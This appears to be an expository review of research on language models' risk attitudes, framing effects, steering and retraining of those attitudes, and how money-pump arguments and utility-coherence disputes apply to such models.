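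The low test scores exaggerate the problem for models with strong preferences. If the gap between two options' scores falls from 10 to 8, the odds change more than sevenfold, but the model still picks the same option practically every time. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model to have the same risk attitude but increasingly large gaps, the test score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The test therefore partly measures how decisive a model is.

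### Risk aversion in three wordings

Every model was risk averse, with the highest β nearly four times the lowest. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the seven open models with two other wordings, one that put the portfolios in a compact list and one that used synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". They also had four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Synonyms | Original, reasoning first |
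|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious model to almost indifferent to risk when the same numbers appeared in a list. The order of the models under the original wording agrees only weakly with their order under the list (Kendall's correlation 0.24) and the synonyms (0.43). The order that Sun and colleagues found across three tasks might also change with rewording, since they tried only one wording of each task.

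Some of the movement in β comes from how it is calculated. Its denominator is the model's response to expected return, which is very weak in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, so a small change in that response produces a large change in β. A model that barely responds to returns also has little risk attitude to measure. Changing the menus, by choosing portfolios at random instead of for statistical efficiency, moved the estimates much less than changing the wording did.

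Comparisons across studies suggest that a narrow disposition is more likely than a broad one. Llama 3.1 8B was more cautious than Gemma 2 9B with portfolios under the original wording, but it went bankrupt far more often on Lee and colleagues' slot machine. GPT-4o was the most risk averse of the five commercial models with portfolios, yet Hartley and colleagues found it close to risk neutral when it reasoned through simple gambles. These studies also differ in format, so the change of task may not be the only cause of the differences in behavior.

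### Training a model towards a chosen attitude

Buchanan and Foster then tried to replace a model's risk attitude. Llama 3.1 8B started with a β of 0.0091. They trained one copy towards 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045. Both targets were less cautious than the original model.

For each training pair, the researchers calculated the two utilities that the target β implies and the gap in scores those utilities should produce. Training adjusted the network's parameters to bring the actual gap closer to this one. It also penalized the model for favouring one of two identical options, changing its choice when the options swapped places, or reacting to a useless third option.

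On portfolios that were not in the training data, the two copies had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Neither 95 percent confidence interval contains its target, although Buchanan and Foster state that both do. Their standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459. The gaps between the β values and their targets are too small to matter for choosing a portfolio. Training took 53 minutes for one copy and two and a half hours for the other.

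The copies also became more consistent, with scores on identical options rising from 0.84 to 0.99 in both. An earlier attempt without most of the extra penalties matched both risk targets almost exactly but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on the test with the useless third option. A model can therefore have a precisely measurable risk attitude and still change its choice probabilities when an irrelevant option is added.

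Liu, Yang and Tam had much less success when they trained the same model on statements about gambling. Buchanan and Foster trained directly on choices, which may explain the difference, but they also tested on the same kind of choice. They did not check whether the copy trained to be almost risk neutral would also bet more boldly on a slot machine or assign less urgent care to a patient. That test would help show whether the training changed a general attitude or taught the model a formula for portfolios.

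The result is compatible with the disposition view, which claims only that a tendency of the trained model governs its choices, not that further training can't change it. An attitude can be stored in the weights (the network's parameters) and apply in every conversation, even if retraining can replace it in less than an hour. A model's risk attitude may therefore belong to only one version of the model. The result also shows that a model can acquire a risk attitude from a formula, without any examples of human choices, but it doesn't show where the original attitude came from.

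The retraining test described at the start uses unrelated training data. Buchanan and Foster's training targeted the risk attitude itself, so they did not test whether the default would survive, say, extra training in programming.

### Changing the attitude without training

A model's risk preferences can also shift while its weights stay the same. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) shifted those of Gemma 2 9B by editing its activations.

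They began by mapping which gambles the model prefers. The model chose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 and $100. A random new gamble then replaced the one it rejected, and the model chose again, without seeing its earlier choices, 3,000 times. Gambles that the model prefers stay longer, so the time each kind of gamble spends as the winner shows its attractiveness to the model. This works if a new gamble's chance of winning is its attractiveness divided by the sum of both gambles' attractiveness. Buchanan and Foster use this formula, which also assumes that a gamble's attractiveness doesn't depend on the alternative.

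The map looked like neither the pattern that expected-utility theory predicts nor the one that prospect theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues judged this by eye, but it is a reason for caution about studies that fit prospect theory's parameters to a model and report σ and λ as if the theory applied.

Next, they asked the model to say in one word how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and calculated which combination of activations, or direction, best predicted the map. Adding this direction to the model's activations while it answered made it choose the risky option more often in four standard gambles, two with gains and two with losses, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction built from the difference between words about risk and words about safety had little effect, so the first direction captured something about choosing and not just the topic of risk.

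The method also changed how the model rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, and what it wrote about them. Steered towards risk, the model called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than other theft. These results suggest a general attitude that covers gambles, ratings and moral judgements, but the evidence would be stronger if a single steering direction had changed both choices and ratings. The researchers calculated a separate direction for each layer and used the layer that worked best for each test, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. In the same model, Lee and colleagues' bet-raising direction did not act as a general taste for risk.

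The direction also depends on how researchers measure the model's preferences. Zhu and colleagues built a second direction by asking the model how much it would pay for each gamble. The two directions had a correlation of −0.63 in the first layer, so they pointed in roughly opposite ways, but the correlation had risen to 0.64 by layer 41.

### Reasoning and the axioms of choice

The models in Buchanan and Foster's main test answered immediately, so their inconsistencies might disappear if they worked through the choice first. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models from several families with and without a "thinking" mode. It tested four axioms that together make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The agent must be able to rank any two options (completeness), and its rankings must be transitive. If it ranks one option between two others, some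 gamble on those two must be equally good to it (continuity). Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not change which of them it prefers (independence). The certainty effect, where people switch their choice after both probabilities are divided by four, violates independence.

Models satisfied the axioms more often with thinking than without. Some of the questions stated a clear goal, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions better. Tak and colleagues conclude that fitting a utility function to models that don't reason is unjustified, because these models often violate the axioms. Buchanan and Foster's conclusion is less harsh, but they reached it after removing the effect of position.

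They then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. With thinking on, it almost always chose whichever had the higher expected value, the gamble or the sure amount. It treated probabilities nearly at face value and showed little loss aversion. An agent that always picks the higher expected value automatically satisfies all four axioms, so the improvement could come from a habit of calculating rather than from more coherent preferences.

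Strange patterns remained where the calculation did not settle the matter. When choosing between a gamble with known even odds and one with unknown odds, the model strongly preferred the known odds, as people do. Asked to price an object, it named a lower price for selling than for buying, the reverse of the endowment effect seen in people. Neither imitation of people nor consistent preferences would produce this reversal, and an agent that acted on such prices would buy high and sell low. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may make models reluctant to ask for much.

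Reasoning did not reduce the effect of position in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return when the model answered at once, and 14 points when it reasoned first. These figures are the model's bonus for the first option divided by its response to expected return. Only one of the four models they tested this way, Qwen 3 8B, belongs to a family with a thinking mode, and asking a model to explain its answer is not the same as training it to reason. The portfolios also depend more on taste than Tak and colleagues' gambles do, because no calculation can determine how much return a given amount of risk is worth. Chandramouli and Gernand's results and Payne's fit the same pattern, in which wording and other surface features matter most where arithmetic gives no answer.

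Tak and colleagues also told the model to feel an emotion. When the prompt described even mild fear, the model almost never gambled, whatever the payoff. Anger made it gamble even when the sure amount was worth more. Its scores on the axioms fell only slightly. A model can be consistent within each role while its risk attitude changes completely between roles, so high scores on the axioms do not show that it has an attitude of its own. Inducing the emotions by changing the activations instead of the prompt produced smaller shifts that still depended on the payoffs.

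### Three meanings of "stable"

These studies mean different things by "stable". It can mean that a model gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt again, that models rank the same from most to least cautious across tasks, or that a choice stays the same when only its presentation changes.

Giving the same answer repeatedly is the weakest evidence that a model has a disposition. Imitation would also tend to produce consistent answers, because a model that continues a familiar kind of story will tend to continue it the same way each time. Inconsistent answers are more informative. Grok 4's varying answers to the same patient may partly explain its strange rankings, although random variation alone would be unlikely to put it last in one task and first in the other two.

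A ranking of models by caution that stays the same across tasks is harder to explain by imitation, since models trained on much the same human writing about patients and markets should not differ from each other in the same way in both. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose the more cautious of two models, but it does not show how cautious either would be. That requires a number such as β that applies to new prompts, and the number is useful only if it does not depend on the wording or the order of the options.

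A model can be stable in one way but not in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices were perfectly transitive in Buchanan and Foster's test, yet it put almost all its probability on one of two identical portfolios. Gemma 4 31B also strongly favored one of two identical portfolios, although its β hardly changed between wordings.

The disposition view requires a tendency that carries over to other tasks and survives rewording, and none of these researchers tested both in the same models. Sun and colleagues could adapt their design to do so by writing three versions of each task, swapping the order of the options, and ranking the six models under every version. If the rankings differed more between wordings of the triage task than between triage and investing, the agreement they found would depend more on the particular prompts than on the models.

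## What money-pump arguments need from a language model

A model that changes its choice when a gain becomes a loss looks like an easy target for a trader who controls the wording. Philosophers have long used stories about such traders to argue that a rational agent must be an expected-utility maximizer. Some writers on AI safety have gone further and predicted that advanced AI systems will become such agents. The stories concern agents with preferences of their own, so what they imply for a language model depends partly on whether its choices come from a disposition or from imitation. (Here a model "pays" when its output accepts a trade that takes money from an account, whoever owns the account.)

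### The axioms

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in a 1940s proof, which showed that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization exactly when they satisfy all four. The arguments below concern transitivity, completeness and independence. The fourth axiom, continuity, plays little part in them.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. The models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test nearly satisfied it once the researchers averaged out the effect of position.

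Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always picks something when offered two options can still violate completeness, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness. A language model that picks each of two options half the time could be indifferent or could have a gap. To tell which, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changes.

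Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Dividing both chances of winning by four, as in the certainty effect, is the same as mixing in a 75 percent chance of nothing. People who then switch from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 one violate independence.

### Paying to end up where one started

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a story set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor.

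| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh the difference in rank. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

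A professor who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. She can see that if she takes B, she will go on to pay for A, leaving her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to end the meeting with contract A in place. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C and would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B. She prefers A to B even with $20 less, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. This version requires her to trust her later reasoning only at points she could reach without having made a mistake.

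Both versions assume that the professor decides by comparing only the options still open to her. Peter Hammond defended expected utility using a principle of this kind in the 1980s. Edward McClennen rejected it and argued that a rational agent can be resolute, that is, adopt a plan and keep to it even when another option looks better at the time. A resolute professor plans to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps A. Gustafsson argues that this reply fails once its defenders spell it out. Whether a language model can be resolute depends partly on whether its earlier plan is still in the text it reads, so an agent that saves notes could be resolute where the same model in a fresh conversation could not.

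A trader can also exploit the certainty effect. The customer starts with a ticket that gives a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and pays $1 to swap it for a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The trader then holds the draw in two stages. The new ticket has a 75 percent chance of becoming worthless in the first stage. If it survives, it has an 80 percent chance of winning $4,000, and the customer pays another $1 to swap it for a certain $3,000. The customer therefore ends up with the same 25 percent chance of $3,000 as the original ticket gave, but has paid $1 if the ticket fails in the first stage and $2 if it survives.

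### One trade in two wordings

A framing effect allows a shorter pump. Let A be the sure $1,500 from the standard framing example and B the even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A trader can truthfully describe both as gains on $1,000 or as losses from $2,000. Suppose a model holds B and, as people tend to, prefers A under the gain wording and B under the loss wording. The trader uses the gain wording and offers A in exchange for B and $1, and the model accepts. The trader then uses the loss wording and offers B in exchange for A and $1. If the model accepts again, it has B and $2 less than it started with.

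A model's answers vary from run to run, so the trader can count only on an average. If the model accepts the first swap with probability 0.9 and, once it holds A, accepts the swap back with probability 0.7, the first round brings the trader

0.9 × $1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × $1 = $1.53.

When the model refuses, the trader can repeat the offer. If the probabilities stay the same, it takes an average of 1.11 offers (1/0.9) to sell a swap to A and 1.43 (1/0.7) to sell a swap back. The trader earns an average of $2 for every 2.54 offers, or about $79 for every hundred.

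These earnings don't prove that the wording matters, because a model that agreed to any proposal 80 percent of the time would pay almost as much in the first round, $0.80 + $0.64 = $1.44. This is a real possibility, since assistants learn in post-training to go along with requests. An experimenter can check by offering the opposite swap under the same wording. A model with a framing effect would usually refuse to pay to move from A to B under the gain wording, whereas an agreeable model would usually accept.

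The models in the framing experiments did not have to pay for their choices, and a fee may change those choices a great deal. Both options here are worth $1,500 on average, and the reasoning models seemed most sensitive to wording when expected values tied. A $1 fee breaks the tie in favour of keeping the current option, so a model that compares expected values might refuse every swap and still show a framing effect when the choice is free. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84 percent of the time under the gain wording and the gamble 95 percent of the time under the loss wording. If the fee changed nothing, it would pay an average of $1.64 in the first round.

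### What the trades take for granted

In each of these stories, one owner holds the goods throughout and bears the loss. A language model usually owns nothing. If a shop uses a model as its purchasing agent, the shop supplies the money, and the model may handle each offer in a separate conversation with no record of the others. If the model's choices lose the shop money, the shop has a bad purchasing procedure, but no one has paid to undo their own choice.

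The stories also assume that preferences stay the same between offers, as Gustafsson states explicitly. Someone who pays for coffee in the morning and for wine instead in the evening isn't being exploited. Likewise, if the loss wording simply changes what a model prefers, its preferences at any one time need not conflict. The natural reply is that the time of day can be a reason to want a different drink, but a new description of the same money is no reason to change one's preference. Gustafsson's principle for such cases is that two outcomes count as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. On that principle, $1,500 is the same outcome whether it is described as a gain or a loss.

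Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more need not be irrational. A trader who makes the gain offer in one conversation and the loss offer in another has information that the model lacks. A fairer test would list both offers in one prompt, in the order they will be made. A model that identified the two descriptions as the same trade could then decline the first swap.

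Finally, the agent has to be willing to pay for what it prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however small, and would give up something to get it. There is a little evidence that models would pay for an imitated preference. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency experiment, a model in some sessions accepted half the payment to receive the currency that people reportedly favoured.

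### A predictable pattern is enough to lose money

A successful money pump could support three quite different claims about a model, and each requires something more than the trades themselves.

| Claim | What it also requires | If the model imitates | If the model has a disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader can take money from it | A pattern the trader can predict | Holds wherever the trader can supply the right cue | Holds, and the trader can expect the pattern in new situations |
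| It is irrational by its own lights | Preferences that belong to the model | Fails, unless one character keeps its preferences throughout | Holds only if the disposition amounts to a preference and not a habit, such as picking the first option |
| It will become an expected-utility maximizer | Something that corrects the loss | Correction may teach it to imitate a careful trader in familiar cases | Correction may change the tendency everywhere, or only the part that costs money |

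A system can be exploited without having preferences. A vending machine that gives too much change loses money to anyone who notices, but we would not call it irrational. Similarly, a trader who knows that a model follows reports of human behaviour could exploit it by supplying a different report before each offer.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this point for beliefs instead of preferences. It considers a body of text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, each writing mostly in a recognizable style. A network that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a high probability after a prompt in the first author's style and a low one after a prompt in the second's. If each author uses their usual style 70 percent of the time, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A trader can then use the second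 style to buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, and use the first style to sell the same bet for 70 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 40 cents whether the claim is true or false. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

Each of the two authors is perfectly consistent, and so is the network's answer to any single prompt. The trader profits because perfect imitation requires different answers in different styles. More data wouldn't help, since the network has already learned the text exactly. Dragonevskiy grants that style is evidence about who is writing, so the network isn't making an error as a predictor. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the network as an adviser, because the style of a question then carries no information about whether the claim is true.

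Dragonevskiy also measured such inconsistencies in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Bets that paired a claim with its negation, or the same claim in two question formats, could extract up to 15 cents per dollar staked. The models are small by current standards and the bets concern facts, so the result doesn't show how much a large model would lose by trading gambles.

### Gambling losses and broken plans

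Losing money at a slot machine differs from being money-pumped, because the player accepts a risk rather than a certain loss. Lee and colleagues' machine triples a bet 30 percent of the time. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer's utility is the square of its money, which makes it risk seeking. If it has $100, keeping the money has a utility of 100² = 10,000, and betting it all has an expected utility of 0.3 × 300² = 27,000, so it bets. The same calculation favours betting everything again after each win.

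If the machine allows five spins, this player goes broke 99.8 percent of the time and otherwise leaves with $24,300, yet it satisfies every axiom. It would have been hard to distinguish by bankruptcies alone from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often lost everything on a large first bet. A money pump needs an alternative that would have left the agent better off in every case. Leaving with $100 is not such an alternative, because it is worse in the cases where the player would have left with $24,300.

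The models' habit of raising their own targets in the investment game is better evidence of inconsistency. Suppose a player with $100 wants to stop at $150 and pays $1 for a device that will cash out automatically at that point. On reaching $150, the player wants to go on and pays another $1 to switch the device off. The player now has $2 less than someone who never bought the device, and is otherwise in the same position. An expected-utility maximizer that learned nothing new along the way would not pay both fees, because if stopping at $150 was the best plan at the start, it would still be the best plan on reaching $150.

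Lee and colleagues didn't offer any such device, so they can't say whether a model would have paid for it. Since each prompt displayed the old target, a model that changed its target may have only departed from the displayed wording, not abandoned a plan. To distinguish the two, an experiment could offer the device and its removal at a price, and state the odds so that a win gives the player no new information. If a model bought both in the slot machine, in the investment game and in a story without gambling, it would have a general tendency to abandon its plans. If it bought both only in a casino, it would more likely be imitating gamblers' stories.

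### The dispute over measured coherence

Calling a model irrational by its own standards requires evidence that its preferences are coherent enough to count as its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered the best-known evidence in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers.

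They then fitted a utility to every event. In their formula, an event *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ² that represents how much the utility varies from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are 1, the model chooses *x* about 76 percent of the time.

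These utilities predicted choices better in larger models. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled triples showed circular preferences, whereas random answers would make a quarter of triples circular. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. They concluded that the models have value systems of their own and do not merely repeat biases from training.

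Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they tentatively attribute to pretraining on overlapping text. The values could therefore be stable and still come from human writing. The low rate of circular preferences also doesn't show much about whether a trader could exploit the models. Events as different as a free parrot and a war are easy to rank, but a trader would look for options that are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster's models were most easily swayed by the order of such options, and averaging answers over the two orders hides that weakness.

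Three replies appeared in 2026. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of events from the same set, ordered from worst to best, by changing one feature. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 100 of these ladders. They offered every version against 30 fixed events, 20 times each, and counted how often models chose each better version at least as often as the worse one all the way up the ladder. A consistent agent would pass nearly every time. The average pass rate across 16 model settings was 59.5 percent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 percent.

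A failure here can produce a cycle of preferences that a trader could exploit. When a model compared the versions directly, it almost always preferred the better one. If it also chooses the fixed event over the better version and the worse version over the fixed event, its preferences form a cycle, as the professor's do.

Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 nano scored 25.3 percent, mini 54.1 percent and standard 41.3 percent. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent, but mini still scored highest. Ajayi and colleagues call the models' consistency an "inherited distributional regularity", meaning a pattern carried over from the training text. They point out that scores were low on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and high on the protection of life.

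The scoring makes both the failures and the successes hard to interpret. A single dip from 50 to 48 percent fails a whole ladder, even if the other six versions are in order. A model that always chooses the ladder event, however bad the version, passes because its score never falls. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, also had notably flat curves. Ajayi and colleagues report two less strict measures, and by these the models did follow the ladders. Choices rose reliably with the quality of the version in 77 percent of cases. The comparison between topics is also weak support for imitation, because it rests on one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

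Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's answers may come from several consistent rankings instead of one noisy ranking. They gave seven open models pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people whom a runaway car might hit. In one cycle of choices, gpt-oss-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

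Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain such results. If a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, then under most simple noise models it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The language models broke this rule more often than chance allows on nearly every task. A set of up to five rankings, each used a certain share of the time, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

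Their test does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' formula as directly as they suggest. The 80 percent rule holds when the noise is equally large for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between options. If A is slightly better than B on average but A's utility varies a lot, A may beat C only 55 percent of the time even though B nearly always beats C. A full circle, in which each option usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first, would refute the formula, because no choice of variances can produce one.

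A money pump would mean something different for a model that uses several rankings. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, from best to worst. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two times in three, which looks like the professor's circle. A trader who starts it with A offers C, then B, then A again, for $1 each time. If the model keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it never completes the circle, because it stops paying when it reaches its favourite. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it completes the circle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent of the time. Each ranking is consistent, so the model loses money because it switches between them. Whether it counts as one agent for the purposes of the argument depends on how long a ranking lasts, which an experimenter could measure by making the three offers in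 one conversation and then in three separate ones.

Chawla and colleagues compare the model to a parliament. The comparison suits the imitation view, since the several rankings their method found could belong to different groups of writers. But the method also found several rankings in questions with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one. That looks like unreliable knowledge rather than a disagreement about values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings exist inside the models.

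The remaining reply concerns whether the preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the measurement on seven models and found consistent rankings, which predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a contest. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Other models judged the two texts without knowing which was which.

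The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could write better, however. An instruction stressing the contest's importance improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the improved text won 77 percent of the time. Telling a model that it was world-class instead of skilled also helped. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts with no stated cause, so the models did not simply ignore the stated consequences.

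Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are no evidence of preferences that guide a model's behavior elsewhere. Their results weaken the case for a broad disposition that covers both choosing between outcomes and working towards them. But a conscientious translator might work equally hard for any lawful client and still care which cause receives the money. A money pump only requires the model to accept trades, and a model could pay to swap B for A every time yet write no better an essay for A than for B. The experiment therefore bears mainly on the claim that a model is irrational by its own standards, because it casts doubt on whether the model pursues its stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because they found them too expensive.

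### From a loss to a prediction

Even if a trader extracted money from a model that had preferences, it would not follow that later versions will be expected-utility maximizers. Thornley points out that philosophers and AI safety writers draw different conclusions from the same trades. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms, while AI safety writers predict that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy them. Something would have to make that happen, such as training that penalizes losing money in these trades.

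Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, since it has no preference between the options in either swap. It would end up with something strictly worse than it started with, but nothing forces it to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, following this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

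Such an agent can't lose money this way, yet it isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because its preferences have gaps. The objection also applies to Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, since they assume that the agent's preferences are complete. But the policy relies on memory. A language model that gets the second offer in a new conversation can't know what it turned down in the first, so a trader could keep steering it toward whichever trades profit the trader.

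Other critics have asked what we would learn if the prediction came true. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, provided the function can assign values to entire histories of the world. Even the professor's payments are the best choice for someone who values a history in which she pays the dean. So knowing that a system maximizes expected utility reveals little about what it will do unless one also knows what its utility depends on. Richard Ngo similarly objected that whether real behaviour counts as coherent depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Gustafsson's principle for deciding when two outcomes are the same addresses this problem, but it relies on a judgement about which differences a rational agent may care about.

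Adam Bales concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, though he thought the reasons for its failure helped to clarify how to model advanced systems. These criticisms leave only a conditional claim. If an agent has circular preferences, foresees the offers, keeps its preferences throughout and always acts on them one step at a time, it will pay for something it could have had for nothing. The claim doesn't cover how often such agents exist or what training does to them.

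Dragonevskiy's experiments show what a correction might look like for beliefs. He trained small models with a penalty equal to the profit a simulated trader could make from their answers. The profit available from bets on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a kind of bet not included in training. But in half the runs, the models became consistent by giving uninformative answers. Adding a second penalty, for inaccurate probabilities, solved that problem. In a test at 7 billion parameters, the model was almost perfectly consistent but also almost maximally confident on most questions, so some of the consistency came from overconfidence.

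A model can be trained to stop losing money in many ways, so a trader's profit from it is a poor guide to what the corrected model will be like. For example, a developer who discovered the framing pump could train the model to refuse every paid swap between the two options. The losses would stop, but the model could still prefer the sure $1,500 under one wording and the gamble under the other.
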